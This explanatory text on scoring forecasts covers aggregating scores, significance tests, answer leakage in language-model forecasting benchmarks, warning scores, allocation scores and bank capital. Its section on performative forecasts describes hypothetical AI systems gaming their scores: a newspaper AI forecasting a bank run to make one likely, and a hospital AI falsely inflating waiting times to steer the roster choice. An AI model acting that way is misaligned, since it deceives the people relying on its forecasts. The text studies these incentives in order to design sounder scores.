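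ScoringBench also reports an effect size, which divides the difference between two models' median scores by the spread of the scores. By this measure, almost all the differences between the leader and the other foundation models are negligible. The label means little here, because the spread comes mostly from the datasets, which differ in units and difficulty. Even XGBoost, whose median CRPS is 26% higher than the leader's, gets the label "negligible". The medians themselves are easier to interpret, and those of the top 28 models on the CRPS differ by at most about 6%. For many users, speed and price will matter more than a difference of that size.

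For the language models, coverage of around 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The 0.7-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 is smaller than this, so their order on coverage is uncertain. Every model falls short of 90% by far more than the standard error, and the 12-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 with low reasoning effort is also far larger than the error.

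A few bad answers can change which model ranks higher on the log interval score. A model that confuses thousands with millions misses by a factor of 1,000 and gets a penalty of 20 × ln 1,000 = 138 for that question. Three such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add 0.41 to the average, more than the difference of 0.32 between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. An evaluator should look at the worst answers before trusting a small lead on this score. If they are unit errors, better instructions may fix them.

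Gneiting and colleagues tested the differences between the weather models separately at 29,040 points around the globe. The tests supported the ranking of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES for pressure and wind. For temperature, the differences between HRES and the AI models that started from ERA5 were not significant at very many points.

Small changes in rank can be informative if they follow a pattern that theory predicts, as the shifts between the CRPS and the log score did in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub. A single swap between neighbours on a leaderboard isn't enough to show such a pattern, so an evaluator can treat the two systems as tied until she has more data.

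## Averaging scores and testing differences

An evaluator has to combine the scores from many cases into one figure, and how she does this can matter as much as the choice of score. A poor method can lead her to pick the wrong system even if she chose a proper score and computed it correctly.

### Large quantities swamp the average

The CRPS, the quantile score and the interval score are in the units of the quantity, so cases with large numbers tend to have large scores. Suppose that two systems forecast next week's hospital admissions in a town and a city. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives a single number, whose CRPS is the absolute error. System A forecasts 20 admissions for the town and 1,050 for the city, and system B forecasts 11 and 1,100. The outcomes are 10 and 1,000. The evaluator can combine the errors in several ways:

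| Method | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | (10 + 50)/2 = 30 | (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5 | A |
| Average after dividing by a naive forecast's past error (4 in the town, 100 in the city) | (2.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5 | (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.63 | B |
| Average error of the logarithms | (0.69 + 0.05)/2 = 0.37 | (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10 | B |
| Average rank | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | Tie |

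System A has the lower average error although it forecast twice as many admissions as the town had. The town contributes only 10 of its 60 points.

The same happens with full distributions. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) considers two quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The CRPS penalizes the same relative error in the spread ten times as much for the second. When researchers test a model by predicting each measuring station from all the others, isolated stations are the hardest to predict, so they count most in the average.

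The extra weight that a plain average gives to large values is not always a fault. Bracher and colleagues defend it for epidemics because public health has most at stake when counts are large. Bolin and Wallin also point out that weighting every county equally in a comparison of disease forecasts gives each resident of a small county more weight than each resident of a large one. Someone who allocates beds nationally can reasonably use the plain average, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know which system works in most hospitals.

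### Ways to even out the scale

| Method | Errors that count equally | Still proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by a scale fixed in advance | Same size relative to that scale | Yes |
| Divide by a baseline's score on the same cases | Same size relative to the baseline's errors | No, but nearly so with many cases |
| Take logarithms first | Same percentage error | Yes |
| Use the scaled CRPS | Same size relative to the uncertainty | Yes |
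| Standardise across systems within each dataset | Same size relative to the gaps between systems | No, but nearly so with many cases |
| Average the ranks | Any win, however small | No, but nearly so with many cases |

A scale fixed in advance can be the average past value of each series or the past error of a naive forecast. Neither the new forecast nor the new outcome affects it, so honest reporting remains the best strategy. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) tried three such scales on retail and spare-parts demand, and all three selected the same model. They still advise checking at least two, because the naive forecast's error can be tiny for a product that rarely sells, which gives that product too much weight.

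A **skill score** compares a system with a baseline. It is usually 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the system's average loss and S_ref is the baseline's, so a skill score of 0.2 means an average loss 20% lower than the baseline's. Dividing every system's average loss by the same baseline average doesn't change how the systems rank, but computing a ratio for each case and then averaging the ratios can.

Suppose the baseline forecasts 10, and the outcome will be 11 with probability 40% and 20 with probability 60%. Under absolute error the honest report is the median, 20. The baseline's error is 1 if the outcome is 11 and 10 if it is 20, so dividing by it makes errors count ten times as much when the outcome is 11. A forecast of 20 then has an expected ratio of 0.4 × 9/1 = 3.6, while a forecast of 11 scores better, with 0.6 × 9/10 = 0.54. The score is no longer proper because, as in the forecaster's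 dilemma, the weight depends on the outcome.

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues recommend also computing the CRPS on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes. Like the stretching functions that Shahroudi and colleagues use, this keeps the score proper. Suppose an epidemic has 100 new cases a day and grows at a rate of 5% a day, reaching 201 after two weeks. A forecast of no growth is too low by 101, and a forecast of 10% daily growth is too high by 204. Both are wrong about the growth rate by the same amount, but on the original scale the no-growth forecast gets about half the penalty. On the log scale, both errors are 0.7. With data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, taking logarithms changed the rankings of models and put more weight on missed upswings and less on missed downturns.

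Zero and negative numbers have no finite logarithm, so evaluators commonly add 1 to counts before taking logs. A forecast of one admission when there are none then has the same error as a forecast of 2,001 when there are 1,000. The effect also depends on the unit, since adding 1 to a river level in metres changes the result far more than adding 1 in centimetres. Adding 1 does not help with Celsius temperatures or electricity prices, which can fall well below zero. For those, an evaluator can divide by a fixed scale instead.

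Taking logarithms can also overcorrect. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is 1% of the mean when the mean is 10,000 and 10% when the mean is 100, so on the log scale even a perfect forecaster has a CRPS about ten times as high for the smaller count. Bosse and colleagues show that taking square roots evens out the scores in this case, while taking logarithms does so when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean.

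Bolin and Wallin's own solution is the scaled CRPS,

SCRPS = E|X − y|/E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

with X and X′ as in the CRPS. This is the tail score by Olafsdottir and colleagues without its threshold. The scaled CRPS accepts zeros and negative values and works with ensembles. It is undefined for a single-number forecast, because the distance between two draws is then zero, and Bosse and colleagues find it harder to interpret than a relative error.

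For ScoringBench, Landsgesell and colleagues also standardise the scores on each dataset by subtracting the average score of all models and dividing by the standard deviation. The result depends on which models take part. If three models score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the best leads the next by 1.22 standard deviations. If a fourth model scores 11, the lead shrinks to 0.02, and the dataset hardly helps to separate the good models. Rankings from standardised scores and from average ranks had a mean correlation of 0.97 in ScoringBench, whose datasets supply up to 3,000 test cases each, but the two methods can disagree when test sets are smaller.

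### Why ranks, medians and prizes mislead

Like a count of wins, an average rank ignores the size of each win or loss. Corani and colleagues simulated 100,000 series from a standard normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. They ranked the two on each series by the quantile score at level 0.99:

| Cases per series | Average rank, correct forecast | Average rank, overconfident forecast |
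|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The correct 0.99-quantile is 2.33 and the overconfident one is 1.98. Whenever the outcome is below 1.98, the overconfident forecast has a slightly smaller penalty. With four cases per series, all four outcomes are below 1.98 in 91% of series, so the overconfident forecast scores better in those series, although its penalties in the rest are far larger. Adding cases to each series helps, but adding series does not. Under the CRPS, the correct forecast had the better average rank even with four cases.

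The researchers found a similar pattern in 30,490 series of daily sales from the M5 competition. For the 0.995-quantile, a Poisson model had the better average rank, while the negative binomial, which allows for more spikes in demand, had the better average scaled score. Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales, but the Poisson model's average rank got worse as the test period grew to 28 days, as expected from the simulation.

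The median of the scores has the same weakness. Suppose a river has a 10% chance of flooding each day. An honest forecaster, who always says 10%, has a squared error of 0.01 on dry days and 0.81 on flood days, an average of 0.09. A forecaster who always says 0% has errors of 0 and 1, an average of 0.10, but her median error is lower, at 0 rather than 0.01. Ranking forecasters by median score therefore rewards saying 0% for any event that happens less than half the time.

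Paying only the top-ranked forecaster also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs. If 20 people all believe an event has a 60% chance and report that, they tie. If one of them reports 100% instead, she has a 60% chance of winning outright, although her expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, in which one forecaster knew the true distributions and 30 others did not. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, and 17.3% of the time when she changed the standard deviation of two of her forecasts. The gain is probably a little overstated, because the researchers picked the best of many distortions. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions. Organisers who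 want to pay for accuracy can avoid the problem by paying a fixed amount minus a multiple of the loss.

AI leaderboards can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions about politics and the economy in 2025, with forecasts made before the 2024 US election. Many answers depend on who wins. A system that assumes one winner has a good chance of an excellent score, while a well-calibrated system that allows for both has almost no chance of ranking first. If many models take part, the leader may well be one that guessed right. Testing over several periods with separate forecast dates makes a lucky guess less likely to keep a model in the lead.

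### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual way to check whether a difference in average scores could be chance is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each case t, the evaluator computes the difference d_t between the two systems' scores. If both have the same expected score, these differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

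where d̄ is the average difference over n cases, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ_k is the covariance between differences k cases apart. If the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Taggart and colleagues used a variant by Hering and Genton for their five forecasters.

The covariances matter because neighbouring cases often resemble each other. Seven-day-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days cover periods that share six days, and a system that misjudges a heatwave does so several days in a row. Suppose the average difference over 365 days is 0.12 and the standard deviation of the differences is 1. Treating the days as independent gives a statistic of 2.29, which looks significant. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation, V is three times as large and the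 statistic is 1.32. The year of data then contains about as much information as 122 independent days.

Dependence between places matters just as much. If one national wave hits 50 regions in the same week, the 50 score differences are closer to one independent observation than to 50. An evaluator can average the differences over the regions each week and apply the test to the weekly averages. For the same reason, Landsgesell and colleagues average the scores from the five parts of each dataset before ranking the models.

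In a very large dataset, the test flags even trivial differences. Corani and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest setting a range of differences too small to matter, then testing whether the true difference lies outside it.

### Why tail scores need more cases

A score that focuses on the tail gets most of its information from a few cases. Corani and colleagues measured the skewness of the scores of a correct normal forecast, which would be zero if the scores were distributed symmetrically. It was 1.9 for the CRPS, 4.1 for the quantile score at level 0.9 and 18.3 at level 0.99.

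To see the effect on a test, take their correct and overconfident forecasts again and assume independent cases. This is roughly how many cases an evaluator needs before the test has an even chance of finding a significant difference:

| Score | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Log score | 330 |
| CRPS | 400 |
| Quantile score, level 0.9 | 1,100 |
| Quantile score, level 0.99 | 1,400 |

For daily forecasts, 400 cases take 13 months and 1,400 take almost four years. If the differences are correlated as in the example above, the evaluator needs three times as long. Only about 14 of 1,400 outcomes would be above the 0.99-quantile, so the test statistic doesn't follow a bell curve closely and the p-value is less reliable.

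### Questions that some systems skip

A system can lower its average loss by leaving out hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average squared error of 0.09 can expect a better average if she skips every yes-or-no question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If the true probability is 30%, for example, a forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21, which would raise her average.

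Suppose system A answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, with average losses of 0.05 and 0.20. System B answers only the easy ones, with an average loss of 0.06. A's overall average is 0.125, worse than B's, although A does better on the questions both answered. Comparing them only on shared questions correctly puts A ahead in this example. But if a system tends to fail during storms, say because its data feed breaks, that comparison leaves out the cases that matter most.

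It is better to replace each missing forecast with a baseline forecast, which a user would have to fall back on anyway. Abstaining then improves a system's score only where its own forecast would have done worse than the baseline.

Averages over time can fail in a similar way. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, used a score that multiplied a forecaster's average loss by the share of the question's life during which she had a forecast in place. Take a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. A forecast p for the first two weeks covers the whole life of the question if the answer is yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is no. The expected loss is

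0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

plus the loss from later weeks, which is zero for a forecaster who switches to 0% after the two weeks. It is lowest at p = 74%, although the true probability is 10%. Dividing by the planned length of the question in both cases would make 10% the best report again.

### When the answer leaks

Proper scores assume that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. To avoid waiting months for answers, developers often test language models on past events and tell them to forecast as if from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which the answer can leak:

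- **The choice of questions.** If a developer in 2025 asks for a forecast, as of 2021, of the year in which a bridge will open, and already knows the answer, that year can't be later than 2025. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another gave themselves away like this.
- **Search results.** A search engine limited to older pages can still return pages that someone has since updated, and it ranks old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
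- **Training data.** Models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in November 2023 when the prompt suggested a later cutoff, although it may have guessed.
- **Revised records.** Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

If the answers to 10% of the questions leaked, those questions are otherwise typical, and a system has a loss of zero on them, its average loss falls by 10%. A significance test can't detect the leak, because leaked answers produce a real and consistent lead. Comparisons between an older and a newer model are especially vulnerable, since the newer one may have seen more of the answers. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that leakage changed published rankings, but they recommend questions about events as recent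 as possible. The safest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

As with the health agency's warning, a forecast can change what it predicts, and a proper score then no longer guarantees honest reporting. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, so a forecast p leads to a run with probability

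p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate once readers have reacted, and their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 100% is inaccurate, because it makes a run 94.6% likely, but its expected squared error is 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The system therefore gets its best score by making a run very likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in general, the forecast with the best expected score is not accurate.

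One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), this makes an accurate forecast possible if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But it gives the forecaster a new incentive to steer the choice of action.

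Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to forecast waiting times under two rosters. Waits would average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 30 under the flexible roster, and 90 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 under the fixed one. If both distributions are normal, an honest forecaster's expected CRPS is 16.9 minutes if the hospital chooses the flexible roster and 2.8 if it chooses the fixed one. The system therefore gets a better expected score by falsely claiming that waits under the flexible roster would average 100 minutes. The hospital then chooses the fixed roster, so nobody can check the false forecast against actual waits.

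### Decision scoring rules

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask how to pay an expert so that he recommends the best action and also forecasts its result honestly. Their answer is to sell him shares in the result. One version works like this:

1. The expert recommends an action and states m, the average value he expects from it.
2. The user takes that action and observes its value, y.
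3. The user pays the expert m·y − m²/2.

The payment equals what the expert would earn if the user offered shares paying y at every price from zero upwards and he bought all those priced below m. He maximizes his expected payment by buying until the price reaches μ, the value he expects, so he reports m = μ. His expected payment is then μ²/2, which grows with μ as long as μ is positive, so he also does best to recommend the action with the highest expected value.

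In the hospital example, let the value be the number of minutes by which the average wait is below two hours. The value is 60 for the flexible roster and 30 for the fixed one, so the expected payments are 1,800 and 450, regardless of the spread of the waiting times. Written as a loss, the rule is ½(m − y)² − ½y², which is half the squared error minus a bonus that depends on the result and cancels the advantage of choosing a predictable action.

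The rule has two drawbacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment that makes the expert recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty about that action's expected value, but not about other features of the result, such as its spread. The hospital could therefore not rely on the expert's probability that a patient waits more than four hours. The user must also be able to put a value on every result.

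Boeken and colleagues relax the first limit for cases where the best action is always better than the others by at least a known margin. The user can then base the payment on the value of the result and add a small ordinary proper score whose range is no larger than that margin. The proper score gives the expert a reason to report the whole distribution for the recommended action honestly, and its small range means the expert can't gain by recommending a worse action whose result is easier to predict.

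*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the need for numerical values by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's result is her own score minus the others' average score for the action taken. Steering the user towards a predictable action improves everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by it. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method on AI models only in a toy environment.

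## Choosing scores for floods, hospitals, banks and public advice

The right score depends on how much the evaluator knows about the people who act on the forecasts. A weather service knows the thresholds for its warnings and can determine the losses that errors cause. A health agency knows it may have to share out scarce beds. A bank regulator knows what the forecast is for, but the bank making it would rather hold less capital. A chatbot developer knows almost nothing about its users' decisions.

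### Flood and storm warnings

Ships' crews, emergency services and households act on weather warnings. Failing to warn them can lead to deaths and property damage, while a false alarm means a lost day's work or a needless evacuation, and somewhat less trust in the next warning.

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, turn these costs into a score. The three work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Their framework, called FIRM (for "fixed risk multicategory"), asks whoever runs the service for

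- the thresholds that separate the warning levels,
- a weight for each threshold, and
- a number α between 0 and 1, which makes a miss cost α and a false alarm 1 − α.

One of their examples is a wind warning for ships, with thresholds of 25, 34 and 48 knots, weights of 1, 1 and 2, and α = 0.7. A forecast pays a penalty for every threshold that it puts on the wrong side:

| Warning issued | No warning needed | Strong wind occurs | Gale occurs | Storm occurs |
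|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Strong wind | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Gale | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Storm | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

As before, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of passing a threshold is above the cost ratio, 1 − α, which is 30% here. With several warning levels, a forecaster should issue the highest one whose threshold has more than that chance of being passed. The score is a weighted sum of the elementary scores at the warning thresholds, which are a few points on the Murphy diagram. For the town with the floodgate, α would be 0.9 and the only threshold would be the top of the wall.

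Many services use measures that give worse incentives. A forecaster can get a perfect hit rate (the share of events that had a warning) by always warning, or avoid all false alarms by never warning. The Bureau's fire-weather service aims for a hit rate of at least 70%, with at most 40% of its warnings false. Taggart and colleagues point out that if the hit rate is comfortably above target near the end of the year but too many of the warnings have been false, the best way to meet both targets is to warn only when a dangerous day is almost certain.

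The critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, encourages weaker forecasters to warn more readily, however much harm misses and false alarms do to users. A forecaster with h hits, m misses and f false alarms so far scores best by warning when the probability exceeds h/(2h + m + f). That threshold is 40% for a skilful forecaster with 80 hits, 20 misses and 20 false alarms, but 25% for one with 50 of each.

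AI flood models are often scored with such measures. *AIFL* (2026), which describes an AI model of daily river flow, reports the false alarm ratio among its three measures of flood performance. It defines a flood as a flow that is rarely reached, using the model's own simulated history to set the threshold for forecasts and gauge records to set the threshold for observations. A model that puts every flow 30% too low can still get a perfect score, because its threshold is also 30% too low. This fairly tests whether the model recognises an unusual flow, but a town with a four-metre flood wall needs a forecast of the actual water level.

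### What a warning score forgives

Two systems with very different faults can have almost the same FIRM score. Taggart and colleagues compared the Bureau's automated rain forecasts with the official ones, which meteorologists edit, at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The thresholds were 50 and 100 mm a day, with weights of 1 and 4, and a miss cost three times as much as a false alarm. The counts for forecasts one day ahead give these results:

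| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 433 | 877 |
| Days over 100 mm with no warning at all (of 114) | 37 | 13 |
| Warnings on days that stayed at or below 50 mm | 205 | 531 |
| Penalty from misses, per 1,000 forecasts | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Penalty from false alarms, per 1,000 forecasts | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Total penalty, per 1,000 forecasts | 7.1 | 7.2 |

(The paper's text gives totals of 7.2 and 7.4, which do not match its own counts.) The difference in the totals is not significant, but the automated system gave no warning on almost three times as many days of very heavy rain as the official forecasts did. If the score penalized a miss more than about 3.2 times as heavily as a false alarm, instead of three times, the official forecasts would score better with the same warnings.

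Splitting the penalty into misses and false alarms is therefore the check to run alongside the score. It also helps improve the warnings. The official forecasts would have scored 7% better if they had triggered warnings at a stated probability of 34% instead of 25%, and the automated forecasts would have scored 3% better at 16%.

If no warning was issued, FIRM gives a 51 mm day the same penalty as a 99 mm day. Where that is too crude, the framework allows a smaller penalty for near misses. With a 50 mm threshold and a discounting distance of 20 mm, the penalty for missing a 55 mm day is a quarter of the penalty for missing a 70 mm day.

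Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, used FIRM to score the Bureau's heatwave warnings for 90 districts over four summers. The Bureau counts misses and false alarms equally, so α is 0.5, and deciding whether to warn counts twice as much as choosing between "severe" and "extreme". At every lead time beyond two days, never warning would have scored better than the real forecasts. False alarms made up most of the penalty at lead times of one day or more. A likely cause is that the Bureau tunes its temperature forecasts to one set of gridded observations and judges heatwaves by another.

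The researchers then fitted a correction on three summers and tested it on the fourth. The corrected forecasts scored better one to six days ahead, and the gain was statistically significant from two days onwards.

Because FIRM scores each forecast separately, it does not reveal warnings that appear and then vanish. The final forecast no longer included 42% of the heatwaves that the Bureau had forecast two days ahead. Between the two-day-ahead and one-day-ahead forecasts, the Bureau cancelled 829 district heatwaves and added 160. Meteorologists had complained of "flip-flopping". Counting cancellations and upgrades revealed the problem, but an index designed to measure flip-flopping showed little of it because the index ignores changes that all go in the same direction.

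Treating misses and false alarms as equally bad is also open to question. Heatwaves kill more people in Australia than any other natural hazard, and Loveday and Carroll ask whether health data would support a different threshold.

Evaluators should score the warning as well as the forecast behind it. The Bureau warns a district when at least 9.5% of its area is forecast to pass the heatwave threshold. If the median forecast is just below the threshold everywhere, the forecast map shows no heatwave, but random local variation will push far more than 9.5% of the area over the threshold. In a simulation with a perfect forecast for every point, the district warnings had a mean penalty of 0.358, which fell to 0.019 after a statistical correction.

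Some services set the colour of a warning by combining severity with likelihood in a grid. According to Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, the UK's Met Office checks its warnings of this kind only subjectively. The grids can also produce poor warnings. Suppose a service puts rain into separate "moderate", "severe" and "extreme" classes and ignores any class with a probability below 10%. A forecast of 9% for each class triggers no warning, but a far less threatening forecast of 11% for moderate and 0% for the others triggers a yellow one. Taggart and Wilke ask instead for the probability of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and so on, and extend FIRM to score these forecasts.

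### Hospital beds and ventilators in an epidemic

Hospital managers and health agencies use forecasts of admissions to make different decisions. A manager who orders supplies for one hospital has the pharmacist's problem and needs a quantile. An agency with a fixed stock of ventilators has to decide where to send them. If it sends too many to one region, the spare ones sit idle while patients in another region go without.

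Epidemic forecasters usually judge models by the weighted interval score (WIS), whatever decision the forecasts will inform. For example, *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) adjusts disease forecasts from TimesFM, a general-purpose AI model for time series, and compares the average WIS across municipalities before and after the adjustment. *EpiFlow* reports each model's WIS relative to its competitors'. Neither comparison shows whether relying on a model's forecasts would get supplies to the right places.

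Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score for the agency's decision:

1. Take a forecast distribution of need for each region and a fixed stock of K units.
2. Divide the stock so that the expected unmet need, added over all regions, is as small as possible.
3. Once the true needs are known, count the unmet need under this division.
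4. Subtract the unmet need that would have remained even with perfect foresight, because K was too small.

The best division gives every region the same forecast probability of running short. If one region had a higher probability than another, moving a unit to it from the other would lower the expected shortage. Like other scores based on realised losses, the allocation score is proper.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 ventilators for two regions, and a model forecasts needs that follow exponential distributions with means of 100 and 400. The agency sends 200 and 800, which leaves each region with a 13.5% chance of running short according to the forecast. If the true needs are 100 and 1,000, then 200 patients go without. Even with perfect foresight, 100 would have gone without, so the score is the difference, 100.

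A second model forecasts means of 200 and 800, twice as many patients as the first, but it leads to the same division and so gets the same score. Its average CRPS is 151 and the first model's is 245, because the first model forecast far too few patients in the second region. The allocation score rewards a model for getting the proportions between regions right and does not penalize errors in the overall level.

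Gerding and colleagues tried the score on forecasts that teams had sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub during the Omicron wave. They imagined a stock of 15,000 units for the 50 states and Washington DC, with one unit needed per admission, and used forecasts made two weeks ahead. The table shows results for 3 January 2022, near the peak, and averages over 13 weeks:

| Method | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | WIS, 13 weeks |
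|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to the truth in many states, but allocations based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score. It generally forecast too few admissions, but its proportions between states were more accurate.

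Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed more. The same four models led on both, though JHUAPL-SLPHospEns ranked first on WIS and fourth on allocation. But only the Hub's combined forecast led to a better allocation than dividing the stock by population. An agency that looked only at WIS would not learn this, because dividing by population isn't a forecast and has no WIS.

The 13-week average depends on a few weeks, because almost any division of the stock works when it is far larger than the need, and almost any division leaves the same shortage when it is far smaller. In three weeks of early December and three of late February, the average score across models was below 100. An agency should therefore look at the scores week by week, and at several stock sizes, before it drops a model. Gerding and colleagues also define an integrated version of the score that averages over possible values of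 K.

The overall level also needs a check, such as the WIS for national admissions, split into its parts for forecasting too high and too low. This check matters most if the agency can still order more ventilators. The allocation score also ignores fairness, because it counts every unmet unit equally and adds no extra penalty when the same rural states go short each week. It assumes that the supplies don't change how many people fall ill, so it doesn't suit vaccines.

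The Hub's teams did not know that researchers would score their forecasts this way. They had submitted only quantiles, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Gerding and colleagues show that applying the score after the fact is improper, and suggest that a hub announce the rule and collect the proposed allocations directly.

### Bank capital

A bank's own model forecasts how much the bank could lose on its trading portfolio, and the regulator uses the forecast to set how much capital the bank must hold. If losses exceed the capital, the bank may fail and cause other institutions to fail too. If the forecast is too high, the bank ties up money it could have used elsewhere. The bank bears the full cost of holding too much capital but only part of the damage from its own failure, so it has an interest in reporting low risk.

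Basel 3 uses expected shortfall, so the matching score is one that evaluates forecasts of expected shortfall and the quantile together. Ziegel and colleagues provide the Murphy diagram for comparing models on this pair. But a consistent score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report affects nothing else, and a bank's report also affects how much capital it must hold.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a quantile alone. Suppose that each unit of capital costs the bank k, and the regulator fines the bank λ times its quantile score at level α. Reporting one unit more costs k in capital and changes the expected fine by λ(F(q) − α), where F is the bank's honest CDF of its losses. The bank's total cost is lowest where

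F(q) = α − k/λ.

With α = 0.99 and k/λ = 0.005, the bank reports its 0.985-quantile. If losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, this lowers its capital by 7%. With k/λ = 0.05, it reports the 0.94-quantile and holds 33% less capital. A heavier fine reduces the incentive to underreport but doesn't remove it. In the first case, the regulator could get the bank to report its 0.99-quantile by scoring at level 0.995, but she would have to know what capital costs the bank.

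She therefore also needs to test whether the reports are right in absolute terms. The Basel 2 rules counted the days on which losses exceeded the reported quantile. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a true 0.99-quantile on 2.5 days on average, a 0.985-quantile on 3.75 days and a 0.94-quantile on 15 days. The count exposes gross understatement within a year, but mild understatement could go unnoticed for many years. The count also misses a model that is right on average but slow to react, such as the historical simulation in the earlier comparison.

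The regulator can use the joint score to detect such a model, so she needs both kinds of evidence. She can compute the joint score for a standard model of her own and require the bank's model to score at least as well.

Both checks cover ordinary trading days. Banks also need to know what they could lose on the extraordinary days when banks fail, so they run stress tests, which estimate the gain or loss in a given scenario, such as a 3% fall in the stock market. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, argue that the usual method, which changes a few market factors and holds all others fixed, can badly understate the danger. Suppose a bank has sold options and loses €2 million for each point that expected volatility rises. If volatility typically rises four points when the market falls 3%, a test that changes only the market leaves out a loss of €8 million. Setting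 the other factors to their average values doesn't give the average loss either, because option values don't change in proportion to those factors.

Cai and colleagues replace the single figure with a prediction interval for each scenario, and judge the intervals by interval scores and by how often they contain the actual gain or loss. Some scenario happens every day, even if only a mild one, so a bank can go back one day, run the test for the market move that followed, and compare the interval with what it actually gained or lost. One of the two methods widens the intervals after misses and narrows them after hits, which guarantees the right coverage in the long run. The other gives more weight to past days that resemble both today's market and the scenario.

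The long-run guarantee applies only to average coverage. If 5% of days are stressful, and 90% intervals contain the result on 92% of ordinary days but only 52% of stressful ones, overall coverage is still exactly 90%. The regulator should therefore check coverage separately for large market moves. This does not bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the forecast was conditional on the size of the move, but selecting the days on which the bank lost most would.

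### Forecasts that a chatbot gives to the public

When a language model tells people how long a visa will take or what a house repair will cost, nobody knows who is asking or what they will do with the answer. One person wants a typical figure, and another has to pick a date for a flight she can't change. Gerding and colleagues make a similar point about epidemic forecasts, whose users vary so much that no single score may suit them all.

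Suppose that the true waiting time for a visa has a median of 30 days and a 0.9-quantile of 57, and that its logarithm follows a bell curve. System A has the right median but, on the log scale, half the right spread. System B has the right spread, but each of its quantiles is 22% too high. If an evaluator computes the CRPS on logarithms, so that errors count as percentages, the two systems tie. Their users fare quite differently:

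| | True distribution | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (days) | 30 | 30 | 37 |
| Chance of waiting longer than that | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 0.9-quantile (days) | 57 | 41 | 70 |
| Chance of waiting longer than that | 10% | 26% | 5% |

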